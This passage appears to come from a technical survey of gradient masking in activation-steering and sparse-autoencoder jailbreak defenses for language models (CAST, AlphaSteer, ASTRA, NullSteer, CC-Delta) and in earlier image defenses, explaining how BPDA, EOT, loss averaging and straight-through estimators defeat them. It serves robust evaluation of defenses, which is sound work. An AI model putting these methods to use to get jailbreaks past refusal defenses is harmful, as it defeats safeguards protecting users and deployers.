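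Gradient masking is harder to diagnose when a defense has several gates. Lee and colleagues combine conditions with "or", so that a model refuses if a prompt looks like hate speech or like a request for a legal opinion, for example. When both gates are open, closing one leaves the refusal vector on. An evaluator who tried a finite change on each gate separately would see no drop in the loss, and could wrongly conclude that the zero gradients were accurate.

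### Hard selection inside sparse autoencoders

Defenses built on SAEs contain thresholds even when the designer adds no gate. The encoder computes a raw value z, called the pre-activation, for every feature, then keeps only some of these values. Two rules for choosing which values to keep are common.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ and outputs the pre-activation z if z exceeds θ, and 0 otherwise. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced it to SAEs as an improvement on ReLU, which sets only negative values to zero and so lets weak false positives through. Shifting all the values down to remove them makes the genuine ones too small. JumpReLU removes the false positives and leaves the rest at full size, but its output jumps at θ. With θ = 2, a pre-activation of 1.99 becomes 0 and one of 2.01 stays 2.01. The slope is 0 below the threshold and 1 above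 it, so it doesn't reflect the jump of 2 at the threshold.

This creates a problem in training, even without an attacker. The loss depends on the threshold θ only through step functions, so for almost any single activation, a small change in θ leaves the loss unchanged and the gradient for θ is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by considering the average loss over many activations. Suppose 1,000 pre-activations lie evenly between 0 and 4. Raising θ from 2 to 2.1 switches off about 25 of them, and raising it to 2.2 switches off about 50. Each one changes the loss by a jump, but the average loss changes almost smoothly. Its slope depends on how many pre-activations lie near the threshold and how large the jumps are.

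To estimate that slope, they replace the true derivative of JumpReLU with respect to θ by

−(θ/ε)·K((z − θ)/ε),

where K is 1 inside a window of width 1 centered on zero and 0 outside it. Only pre-activations within ε/2 of the threshold contribute. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy, and a wide one biases it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains SAEs on medical text, uses the same substitute.

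This repair doesn't help an attacker. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' pseudocode, the substitute derivative applies only to the threshold θ, and the derivative with respect to z is still 0 below θ and 1 above it. After training, θ is fixed and the substitute is no longer used. An evaluator who backpropagates through such an encoder gets these slopes of 0 and 1, and has to add a surrogate gradient for z to see what switching a feature on or off would do.

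The other common rule, top-k, keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2 and pre-activations of 3, 2.01 and 2, the output is (3, 2.01, 0). Raising the third value by 0.02 changes the output to (3, 0, 2.02), a switch that could not be predicted from the derivatives beforehand. A disturbance can change which features top-k keeps, but not how many. JumpReLU features switch independently of one another, so a disturbance can also change how many are active. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), noise added during training reduced the number of active JumpReLU features to as few as 122, against a target of 256.

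Top-k has no threshold to train, but a feature outside the top k receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so that loss can't train it to activate again. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90 percent of features stopped activating altogether without countermeasures. Better initial weights helped, as did an extra loss term that trains these dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With both, only 7 percent of the 16 million features in their largest autoencoder were dead. An attacker who would benefit from activating a dormant feature also gets no gradient through it, like the optimizer without the extra term.

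For some features, though, a zero gradient correctly indicates that no attack could turn them on. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyzes what happens when activations share a large constant offset. In the extreme case, the offset alone determines which features make the top k. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, 99.2 percent of the features are then off for every input.

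Whether any of this hinders an attack depends on what the defense does with the selected features. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tested a defense called CC-Delta on four models, with SAEs that use JumpReLU, top-k or a variant of top-k. CC-Delta encodes h, adds a fixed shift to chosen features, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. Decoding is linear apart from a constant, so everything except the shift cancels:

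h' = h + v,

where v is a fixed vector. The hard selection disappears from the operation, and the Jacobian is the identity. Assogba and colleagues compared the full computation with the single addition and found an average relative difference below two parts in ten million. The addition was also 13 to 29 times faster. An evaluator should attack that version, since it avoids the false zeros that appear when software treats the reconstruction error as a constant.

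The selection still affects h' when the edit depends on a feature's own value. With the error added back, O'Brien and colleagues' clamp computes h' = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ, where c is now the clamp's constant. When feature i enters the top 32, zᵢ jumps from 0 to the value that put it there, so h' jumps too.

### k-winners-take-all, a defense made of discontinuities

The discontinuities in the defenses above are side effects, but *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) adds them to an image classifier on purpose, to make its gradients useless to an attacker. It replaces every ReLU with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which applies the top-k rule to a layer's whole output. The main setting keeps a tenth of the values at each layer.

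In their argument, when one unit displaces another, as in the example above, the next layer loses one column of its weights and gains a different one, so its input jumps. The jump can change which units win there, and so on through the network. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in wider layers with random initial weights, smaller input changes are enough to alter the set of winners. In a wide network, almost any step an attacker takes should therefore cross a discontinuity, and the gradient computed before the step no longer applies after it.

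Xiao and colleagues argued that the discontinuities do not obstruct training, which also follows gradients, because they are sparse when the weights change instead of the input. In a wide enough network, different training images activate nearly separate sets of units, so a small weight update changes the winners for only a few images at a time, and the total loss stays almost smooth.

They also anticipated BPDA, which had defeated earlier defenses of this kind. They knew of no smooth approximation to a k-WTA network. They wrote that even if one existed, an attacker would have to use it at every layer, and the errors would accumulate until the estimated gradient was useless.

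Their experiments seemed to support them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images, the strongest attack they tried left an ordinary ReLU network with 0 percent accuracy and a k-WTA network with 13.1 percent. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, raised these figures to 43.6 and 50.7 percent. Xiao and colleagues also checked whether black-box attacks did better than white-box ones, a known symptom of obfuscated gradients, and found that they didn't. But all their black-box attacks created images on another network and transferred them to the defended one. As Tramèr and colleagues pointed out, such attacks are often weak unless the two networks are very similar. The evaluation didn't include attacks that query the defended network directly.

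Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, instead of the 20 to 40 used in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly instead of falling steadily, and the attack seemed to succeed by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction, changing the image by at most 0.1 percent. The loss stayed roughly constant on each of a series of plateaus and jumped between them. The gradient at any point was correct for its plateau, but the plateaus were far narrower than an attack's steps.

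They therefore averaged out the discontinuities. At each of 100 steps, the attack computed the gradient at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and moved along the average. The noise was about as large as the total change the attacker was allowed. The attack computed about two million gradients per image.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (percent) | No attack | Attacks by Xiao and colleagues | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
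|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9 | 0 | not tested |
| k-WTA | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.6 | not tested |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the original claim for the last network as 50.0 percent.) The bottom two rows are the strongest evidence against the defense. Adversarial training gives an ordinary network substantial robustness, and k-WTA removed nearly all of it, probably because adversarial training needs an attack that works. If discontinuities keep the training attack from finding images that fool the network, the network never learns to resist them.

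The averaging attack used no smooth approximation of k-WTA, so it did not test Xiao and colleagues' argument about BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues leave finding such an approximation as an exercise for readers. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the defense fails even if the argument is correct.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) later evaluated defenses without using the defended networks' gradients. They queried each defense for labels, trained a substitute network on them, and attacked the substitute. Against the resulting images, k-WTA did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse. They attribute its small deficit on CIFAR-10 to differences between two software libraries, which would mean that the defense itself had almost no effect.

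The averaging method doesn't carry over directly to a gate like CAST's. Each plateau in a k-WTA network has a slight slope, and averaged over thousands of plateaus, these slopes evidently pointed the right way often enough to guide the attack. In the toy gate, every gradient is exactly zero, and so is the average of 20,000 of them. The attacker has to average losses instead, much as the training of JumpReLU thresholds relies on an average loss. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.3 added to x = 0.8, about 16 percent of the noisy copies fall below the threshold of 0.5, so the average loss is 4.37. At x = 0.7, about 25 percent do, and the average is 3.99. The averaged loss therefore decreases toward the threshold, and computing it takes only forward passes. The noise must be wide enough to reach the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.03, a start at 0.8 is ten standard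 deviations away, and the average loss stays at 5.

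## Projections that remove or confine directions

A fixed projection is a linear map, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere and gives the exact effect of a change of any size. Clamps and gates lack this property. A projection hinders gradient attacks only if the defense adds something nonlinear to it, or if the resulting map stretches some directions far more than others.

### Removing one direction

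The simplest projection removes the component of h along a direction v of length 1:

h' = h − v(v·h) = (I − vvᵀ)h.

Arditi and colleagues projected out the refusal direction to make models comply. A defense would instead project out a direction v associated with harmful behavior. The projection's Jacobian is I − vvᵀ, the same as an active cap's, and it removes the gradient's component along v. An attacker can sometimes gain by pushing an activation to where a cap is inactive, but the projection is active everywhere.

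If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the component of h along v is 2, and removing it gives h' = (2, 1) − 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). If the attacker's loss is h'₁² + (h'₂ − 1)², it starts at 3.2, and its gradient with respect to h' is (1.6, −3.2). Multiplying by I − vvᵀ gives the gradient with respect to h, (2.56, −1.92), which has no component along v.

The deleted gradient component could not have helped the attacker. Moving h by 10 along v, to (8, 9), raises h's component along v to 12, and h' = (8, 9) − (7.2, 9.6) = (0.8, −0.6), as before. No move along v changes the output, so the gradient along v is correctly zero. Following the rest of the gradient lowers the loss to 0.64, the lowest value that any h can reach. Without the defense the attacker could reach 0, so the projection provides some real protection, and the gradient reflects it correctly.

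Adding a constant vector afterwards, which fixes the component along v at a chosen value, does not change the Jacobian.

Arditi and colleagues also showed that removing a direction throughout a model is equivalent to editing its weights. Suppose a layer adds Wt to the activation x, where W is one of its weight matrices and t is that matrix's input. Removing v from the sum gives

x + Wt − vvᵀ(x + Wt).

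If earlier removals have left x with no component along v (vᵀx = 0), the expression simplifies to x + (W − vvᵀW)t. The defended model then computes the same function as an ordinary model with the matrices W − vvᵀW, so the defense adds no obstacle to gradient attacks that work on ordinary networks. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses the two versions interchangeably.

The equivalence requires removal at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computes a direction at layer 40 of a model and removes it at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise write the component back. Some of the behavior it studies still appeared, in 9 completions in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other. An attacker may still succeed through the routes that produced these completions, and the projection does not hide those routes from the gradient.

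Removing a direction can also damage the model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees the projected activation is meaningful, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense. Such a model would be useless, though it would resist most jailbreaks without masking any gradients.

### AlphaSteer's null space

AlphaSteer adds a correction that depends linearly on the activation:

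h' = h + λΔh.

The matrix Δ should turn benign activations into zero and malicious ones into the refusal direction r. Sheng and colleagues construct it in three steps:

1. They record the activations of about 14,000 benign prompts and make them the columns of a matrix H_b. For a vector x of length 1, xᵀH_bH_bᵀx is the sum of the squared components of these activations along x. It is zero only if no benign activation has any component along x. The vectors with this property form the null space, and the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero span it.
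2. They make those eigenvectors the columns of a matrix U. The projector P = UUᵀ keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space, so PH_b = 0.
3. They make the activations of 2,000 malicious prompts the columns of H_m and find the matrix M that minimizes ‖MPH_m − R‖² + α‖MP‖², where every column of R is r. The first term pulls the corrections toward r, and the second discourages large entries. Then Δ = MP.

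The last step is a regularized least-squares problem with an explicit solution:

M = RH_mᵀP(PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for matrices without one.

AlphaSteer treats the smallest 60 percent of the eigenvalues as zero. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this leaves about 1,638 of 4,096 dimensions for benign activations. Those dimensions hold between 95.9 and 99.3 percent of the squared length of benign test activations, depending on the layer. The remainder can be 4.1 percent of the squared length, or 20 percent of the length, so the correction on benign prompts is small but not zero.

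It can matter more on prompts unlike the calibration data. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested benign prompts that shared the structure or key words of a harmful one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaSteer reduced the share of these prompts that the model did not refuse from 97.1 to 73.8 percent. Most of the drop came from prompts with the same structure.

Because every column of R is the same vector, Δ has a simpler form than the general notation suggests. It equals rwᵀ for a single vector w, so

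h' = h + λ(w·h)r.

Every correction lies along r, and the score w·h sets its size. The score is close to 0 for benign activations and, if the fit is good, close to 1 for malicious ones. AlphaSteer therefore resembles CAST without the step function.

The Jacobian is I + λΔ = I + λrwᵀ, which is constant. If g is the gradient with respect to h', the gradient with respect to h is

g + λ(r·g)w.

The second term captures how h affects the amount of steering, information that CAST's step function removes. If moving toward refusal raises the attacker's loss, r·g is positive and gradient descent lowers the score.

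Suppose the benign activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). H_bH_bᵀ then has 14 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the null space is the second axis. Let the malicious activations be (1, 2) and (3, 2), with r = (4, 0), α = 0 and λ = 1. The score must be 1 when h₂ = 2, which gives w = (0, 0.5) and

h' = (h₁ + 2h₂, h₂).

The benign activation (3, 0) doesn't change, while (1, 2) becomes (5, 2). The gradient of h'₁ with respect to h is (1, 2), so an attacker who lowers h₂ by 2 lowers h'₁ by 4, which cancels the whole correction.

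The formula also allows the score to go below zero. At h = (1, −2), the correction is (−4, 0), which pushes the activation away from refusal. It would take experiments to determine whether a real prompt can produce such an activation, but the possibility is visible in the gradient.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) identifies a related weakness, arguing that a defense cannot detect an attack whose activations lie inside the benign reference it uses for comparison. Under AlphaSteer, such activations have Ph ≈ 0 and receive almost no correction. The weakness is real, and an attacker can find it by following the gradient.

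### Poor conditioning

The matrix I + λrwᵀ is invertible unless λ(w·r) = −1, so AlphaSteer normally deletes no part of the gradient. It can still distort the gradient enough to slow an attack. The condition number measures this distortion as the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

In the example above, the Jacobian stretches one direction by 2.41 and another by 0.41, for a condition number of 5.8. Now suppose that malicious activations stand out less from benign ones, with h₂ = 0.2 instead of 2. To produce a score of 1, w must be (0, 5), and the edited activation becomes

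h' = (h₁ + 20h₂, h₂).

The two factors are now about 20 and 0.05, and the condition number is about 400.

Suppose the attacker's loss is the squared distance between h' and some target. Without the defense, gradient descent on h can reach the target in one step of the right size. With the defense and the best fixed step size, reducing the distance a hundredfold takes about 80 steps in the first version and 370,000 in the second, because a step short enough not to overshoot in the steep direction makes almost no progress in the shallow one.

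In the second version, every derivative is correct, and an attacker who corrected for the stretching could again reach the target in one step. Without that correction, the defense would seem robust if the attack stopped after a few hundred steps. The second version might therefore count as masked under definitions of gradient masking that depend on whether the gradient points in a useful direction.

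GCG is less sensitive to step size because it computes the actual loss of each shortlisted token replacement. But if w is very long, the term λ(r·g)w dominates the gradient. The shortlist then favors replacements expected to change the score and may omit others that would reduce the loss in other ways.

Sheng and colleagues attribute GCG's slow progress against AlphaSteer to a more complex geometry. But at a steered layer the defense is only a linear map, and an evaluator can compute its condition number from λ, r and w. A larger α in the fit shortens w. Steering several layers can compound the distortion, so the condition number for one layer may understate the total distortion.

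### ASTRA's rectified correction

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, built ASTRA for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. ASTRA subtracts a direction v, which points toward harmful behavior, from the model's activations. To find v, they optimized 16 images to jailbreak the model and hid random subsets of each image's tokens to estimate which ones contributed most to the jailbreak. They then averaged the differences between the activations with and without the 15 most influential tokens over the images.

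With v scaled to length 1, the defense computes

h' = h − α·|h|·max(c, 0)·v,

where c is the cosine of the angle between h − h₀ and v. The calibration activation h₀ is an average over tokens that the model generated when describing 21 ordinary images. Wang and colleagues subtract it because activations tend to cluster far from the origin, where they all make similar angles with v.

If h₀ were zero, |h|c would be the component of h along v, and α = 1 would remove it exactly. But the chosen values of α range from 5 to 15. At α = 7, a component of 1 would become −6, so the defense reverses the component instead of removing it.

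When c is negative, the correction is zero and stays zero under small changes, so the Jacobian is the identity and the gradient passes through h unchanged. Only the derivative of the correction is zero. An attacker relying on the gradient can't tell from it that a large step could turn the steering on, but this would usually hinder the attack rather than help it.

When c is positive, let s = α|h|c be the strength of the steering and a = h − h₀. The Jacobian is I − v(∇s)ᵀ, with

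∇s = α[c·h/|h| + (|h|/|a|)·(v − c·a/|a|)].

The first term appears because steering increases with the length of h, and the second because it also increases as the activation turns toward v. As c falls to zero, the first term vanishes but the second approaches α(|h|/|a|)v. The attacker therefore has a usable gradient right up to the threshold, unlike with CAST's gate. The function is continuous at the threshold but not differentiable there.

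For example, if h₀ = 0, v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the first coordinate changes sign when it is positive and otherwise stays the same.

| h₁ | h'₁ | True slope | Slope if s is treated as a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

An attacker who wants to maximize h'₁ can follow the true slopes from either side to h₁ = 0, where h'₁ reaches its maximum of 0. The last column shows what happens if the attack software computes the steering strength but leaves it out of backpropagation. At h₁ = 3, the attack would raise h₁ to 4, and h'₁ would fall to −4. This error in the test gives the gradient the wrong sign, and an evaluator could mistake the failed attack for robustness.

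An attack on ASTRA must also apply the steering at the right positions, because the defense edits only the activations of generated tokens. As in a test of CAST, a combined pass over the prompt and the target reply must treat only the reply's positions as generated and compute s separately at each. The model predicts the reply's first token from the last position of the prompt, which ASTRA does not edit, so a loss on that token alone would not involve the defense. With a longer target, the gradient passes through s at the reply's positions and then back through the attention steps to the image's pixels.

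Wang and colleagues give their adaptive attacker v, h₀ and α, but do not describe how the steering enters the attack's forward pass. *CounterSteer* (2026), which presents a defense against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, is more explicit. Its strongest attacker receives the exact direction and strength, and computes gradients through the defended model as deployed. A weaker attacker rebuilds the defense from its published recipe and attacks the copy, whose gradients may differ slightly from the original's.

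### NullSteer

NullSteer combines AlphaSteer's null space with the image-masking technique from ASTRA. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, use the update

h' = h + λMPh,

whose Jacobian, I + λMP, is again constant. There is no cosine and no rectifier, so the gradient passes through the correction for every h.

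The method differs from AlphaSteer in how it fits M. The columns of R are activations recorded while the model refused different queries, so they can differ, and the correction can point in different directions for different inputs. The fit also adds a term, β‖MPH_m − V‖², where the columns of V are the changes in activation caused by masking influential image tokens.

The published formulas have two problems. Zhu and colleagues describe the extra term as discouraging the harmful directions in V, but as printed it is smallest when the correction equals V, which would add those directions. Their explicit solution also does not minimize the stated objective. It contains the matrix PH_mH_mᵀP + (α + β)P, where the exact minimizer has (1 + β)PH_mH_mᵀP + αP. Neither problem affects the argument about gradients, because any fixed M gives a constant Jacobian. But an evaluator who rebuilds M from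 the paper may attack a different defense from the one Zhu and colleagues tested. Taking the matrix from the running system avoids this.

They also report that using more benign activations helps little beyond about eight. Eight vectors span at most eight dimensions, so their exact null space would include nearly the whole activation space. P would then be close to the identity, and a benign input unlike those eight could receive a substantial correction.

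### How a projection can come to mask gradients

A projection can mask gradients when its Jacobian depends on h, because the derivative at one point may not predict how the output changes farther away. This can happen when a defense selects which direction to remove. Suppose it stores the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and removes whichever has the larger component in h. It turns (3, 2.9) into (0, 2.9), where the gradient with respect to h₁ is zero. If the attacker lowers h₁ to 2.8, the defense removes the other direction and the output becomes (2.8, 0). Each of the two projections is linear, but the zero gradient is misleading because changing h₁ can switch which projection is applied.

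Normalization can have a similar effect. Removing the first coordinate of a two-number activation leaves (0, h₂). If the defense then rescales the result to length 10, the output is (0, 10) for every positive h₂ and (0, −10) for every negative one. This is a step function, with zero slope on both sides of the jump. With more dimensions, the output can turn gradually instead of jumping, but the derivative is still less reliable when the remaining vector is short. Rescaling a vector from length 0.01 to length 10 magnifies small changes perpendicular to it a thousandfold, and the derivative is reliable only for changes much smaller than 0.01.

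Whether rectification hides useful gradient information depends on which side of the threshold the attacker wants to reach. ASTRA's correction is off where the attacker normally wants it off. An activation cap is also a rectified projection, but its zero gradient misleads an attacker who needs the component to rise above the floor.

A defense could also replace h with the nearest point in some set of allowed activations. If the set is a linear subspace, the nearest point is given by a fixed linear projection, and the gradient is correctly zero along the directions it removes, because moving h along them doesn't change the output. If the set is a list of stored activations, the output jumps where the nearest entry changes, and its gradient is zero everywhere else.

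To project onto a curved set, software often has to find the nearest point by repeated small adjustments. Backpropagation must pass through every adjustment, and the gradient can shrink or grow as it does. If the software treats the search as a single operation with no derivative, the gradient stops there. Some image defenses run such a search to project an image onto a learned manifold, a curved surface meant to contain natural images.

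## Approximate gradients for components that block them

An attacker who knows how a defense works can leave it running and substitute a smoother function only when computing the gradient. Researchers developed this idea and two related ones against defenses for image classifiers. Most of those defenses apply a function g to the image x before passing it to a classifier f, so the defended system computes f(g(x)). The same mathematics applies to a latent defense, where the activation h replaces x and the model's later layers replace f.

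### Treating the defense as the identity

Many image defenses, such as those that remove noise or compress the image, return an image close to the input. Athalye and colleagues therefore approximate the derivative of such a defense g by that of the identity function, which is 1. The attacker runs the defense, computes the gradient of the classifier f at g(x), and applies it to the original x in place of the gradient of f(g(x)).

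Suppose g rounds a number to the nearest whole number, and the attacker minimizes (g(x) − 3)², starting from x = 7.2. The loss is 16 and its true derivative is 0. Using the identity's derivative in place of g's gives 2 · (7 − 3) = 8, and a step size of 0.1 moves x to 6.4, where the loss is 9. Some later steps leave the loss unchanged because x hasn't crossed the next rounding boundary. After ten steps, x is 3.4 and the loss is 0.

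The approximation works here because rounding changes a number only slightly. If g changes its input by at most δ, then moving the input by d changes the output by d, give or take 2δ. Rounding has δ = 0.5, so moving the input by 10 changes the output by between 9 and 11. If the move is shorter than 2δ, the output may not change at all, which is a bigger limitation for defenses that change h a lot, because their δ is large.

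The substitution predates its use in attacks. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls it the straight-through estimator and credits it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It was meant for training networks whose units output 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. The paper describes the estimate as biased, but with the right sign for a single layer of such units. The sign may be wrong through several layers, which is a reason for caution with latent defenses that edit many layers.

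### Why the stand-in stays on the backward pass

BPDA generalizes the straight-through estimator to any differentiable stand-in ĝ that resembles g. In the notation used above for latent defenses, it computes

∇L(x) ≈ J_F(x)ᵀ · J_ĝ(h)ᵀ · ∇ℓ(g(h)).

The approximation changes only the middle factor. The last factor is still the sensitivity of the loss at g(h), the activation that the real defense produces, and the attack still records the defended model's loss.

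Using ĝ on the forward pass as well would mean attacking a different model. The attack could then lower the loss by exploiting differences between ĝ and g, and the resulting input may fail against the real defense. Athalye and colleagues tried using ĝ on both passes against two image defenses. It didn't work at all against one and was many times less effective than BPDA against the other.

BPDA also applies to differentiable operations with unhelpful gradients, such as a saturated tanh. It often needs more steps than ordinary gradient descent because each step uses a slightly inaccurate gradient.

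### Averaging over a defense's randomness

Some defenses transform their input at random on every run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss instead of the loss on one run. If t is a random transformation, then

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)),

where E is the average over the defense's randomness and t₁, …, tₙ are n independent draws. Averaging 40 draws reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of about six.

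One defense resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which left 32.8 percent accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. According to Athalye and colleagues, the original attack had overfitted to the fixed set. EOT with freshly drawn sizes and positions reduced accuracy to 0 percent, even when an attack had to succeed in all ten trials to count.

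The attack has to do this averaging at each step. To test a defense that blends the input with random other images, its designers ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting changes to the image, which left accuracy at about 57 percent. Tramèr and colleagues backpropagated through the blending at every step and reduced accuracy to 43.9 percent, close to the 42.5 percent of the same classifier without the defense.

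The formula assumes that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. This fails for a step function, as the toy gate showed, so EOT alone can't restore the gradient of a hard gate.

Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) is the image defense in this group most like a latent defense. At each layer it randomly sets some activations to zero, keeping large ones more often than small ones, and scales up those it keeps. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging ten gradients per step and reported an accuracy of 0. Two years later, Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that the attack had targeted a weakened copy. SAP averages its output over many runs, but the copy did not, so it had to drop fewer activations than SAP does to keep its accuracy on unattacked images.

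The original attack usually failed against the correct version of SAP, even with more than 10,000 steps. Images optimized on the undefended network worked better, making SAP give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 70 percent of the time. Carlini and Dhillon, the latter one of SAP's designers, therefore kept the defense on the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent. SAP was about as weak as first reported, although the original attack hadn't shown that.

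### Defenses that search for an allowed point

Other image defenses replace the input with a nearby image to which a generative model assigns high probability. PixelDefend searches for the most probable image within a small distance of the input, and the PixelDefend paper claimed 46 percent accuracy under attack. The paper dismissed attacks on the whole system because backpropagating through the search took a lot of computation and the gradients vanished. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating the search, and accuracy fell to 9 percent.

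Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. For each input x, it searches for the z that brings G(z) closest to x, and the classifier sees G(z). Here a change of variables can remove the search altogether. Suppose the attacker considers only images of the form x = G(z). A perfect search would return them unchanged, so g(G(z)) = G(z) and

f(g(G(z))) = f(G(z)).

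The right-hand side no longer contains g, and the attacker can differentiate it with respect to z. This change of variable is called reparameterization. For example, if a defense moved every point in the plane to the nearest point on the unit circle, the attacker could write x = (cos z, sin z) and do gradient descent on the angle z.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to find images on the generator's manifold that the classifier misclassified. They succeeded every time, with changes about 1.4 times as large as an undefended classifier required. But the images didn't fool Defense-GAN itself, because its imperfect search moved them to other points, so g(G(z)) = G(z) did not hold in the real system. A BPDA attack on the actual search succeeded 45 percent of the time.

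Reparameterization is harder to use against a latent defense because an attacker can submit the image G(z) but not an activation. An attacker who finds an activation that the defense would leave unchanged and that leads to a harmful answer still needs a prompt that produces it. BPDA avoids this problem because its gradient continues back to the input.

### Results for the nine defenses

The table shows the accuracy of the nine defenses in the 2018 study under attack. The first seven rely on obfuscated gradients. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.031 and 0.015 are the limits on the change to each pixel, while 0.005 is an average change over the image. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

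| Defense | Data, allowed change | Main technique | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | BPDA | 0 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, 0.005 | BPDA, EOT | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | High-confidence images | 5 |
| SAP | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | EOT | 0 (0.1 in the erratum, with BPDA) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | EOT | 0 |
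| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | BPDA | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 | BPDA | 55 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Ordinary gradients | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | Ordinary gradients | 15 |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six defenses in the table as fully circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. They could not reduce the accuracies claimed for the last two. The rows are not a ranking, because MNIST is much easier to defend than ImageNet. Some designers also proposed combining their defense with adversarial training, but the table shows those defenses alone.

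Thermometer encoding is the closest of the nine to a gate. It replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that record whether the value is above 0.1, above 0.2, and so on. On the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit with a ramp that is flat below the bit's threshold and rises with slope 1 above it. (Their printed formula recovers the bit by rounding the ramp down, which always gives 0. It should round up.) With adversarial training added, the designers had measured 80 percent accuracy. BPDA reduced it to 30 percent, below the 47 percent that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. As with k-winners-take-all, training against a weak attack had made the network less robust.

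Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is a score proposed for detecting adversarial images, based on how far an image's activations lie from their nearest neighbors. Its designers tried to lower the score by gradient descent and failed. The gradient accounts only for distances to the current neighbors, but changing the image also changes which neighbors are nearest. Athalye and colleagues did not need an approximate gradient for LID, because images that the classifier misclassified with high confidence also passed the detector.

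### Exact gradients first

Some operations that seem to need an approximate gradient are actually differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defense that keeps only the k largest frequency components of an image and classifies the reconstruction. Its designers had never attacked the complete system. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the defense in software that computes derivatives automatically. The hard selection of k components did not stop an ordinary attack, which fooled the defense by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended classifier.

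*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a similar case for language models, testing a defense on Falcon-Mamba, which uses a recurrent scan instead of attention. The fast code for this scan did not support backpropagation, so the GCG attack ran through a slower version of the same computation. Over 100 harmful behaviors, the defense reduced the attack success rate from 22 to 6 percent. The slower version restored gradients that the fast code failed to compute, but reimplementing a step function would not help, because the function itself is flat.

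### Stand-ins for clamps

For a hard cap, the identity restores the useful part of the gradient along with some useless parts. In the first toy example, the model doubles x, caps h₁ at 3 and sets h₂ to 0. At x = (4, 2.5), the true gradient is (0, 0), and the identity gives (8, −4). With a step size of 0.1, x₁ falls to 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and then 0.8. The loss stays at 5 for three steps and drops to 1.36 on the fourth, when h₁ falls below the cap. An evaluator who stopped after three steps would conclude that the attack wasn't working.

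Meanwhile, x₂ rises at every step without effect, because the defense discards h₂. This is harmless in the example, but in a real model the same input affects many coordinates of the activation, so a false gradient on one coordinate can work against a correct gradient on another. It is better to use the identity only where the zero gradient is misleading. For the cap along the Assistant Axis, this means keeping the exact Jacobian when the attacker wants a lower component and using the identity when the attacker wants a higher one.

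A saturated tanh clamp needs a substitute with a suitable slope. In the earlier example, the move from a distance of 10 to 1.1 has an average slope of 0.11. The true slope at the starting point is far smaller, and the identity's slope of 1 is far larger. Lowering the tanh's β to 0.05 gives a slope of 0.08, the closest of the three. These differences matter when many coordinates are saturated to different degrees, because the identity has the same slope for all of them.

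### Stand-ins for gates

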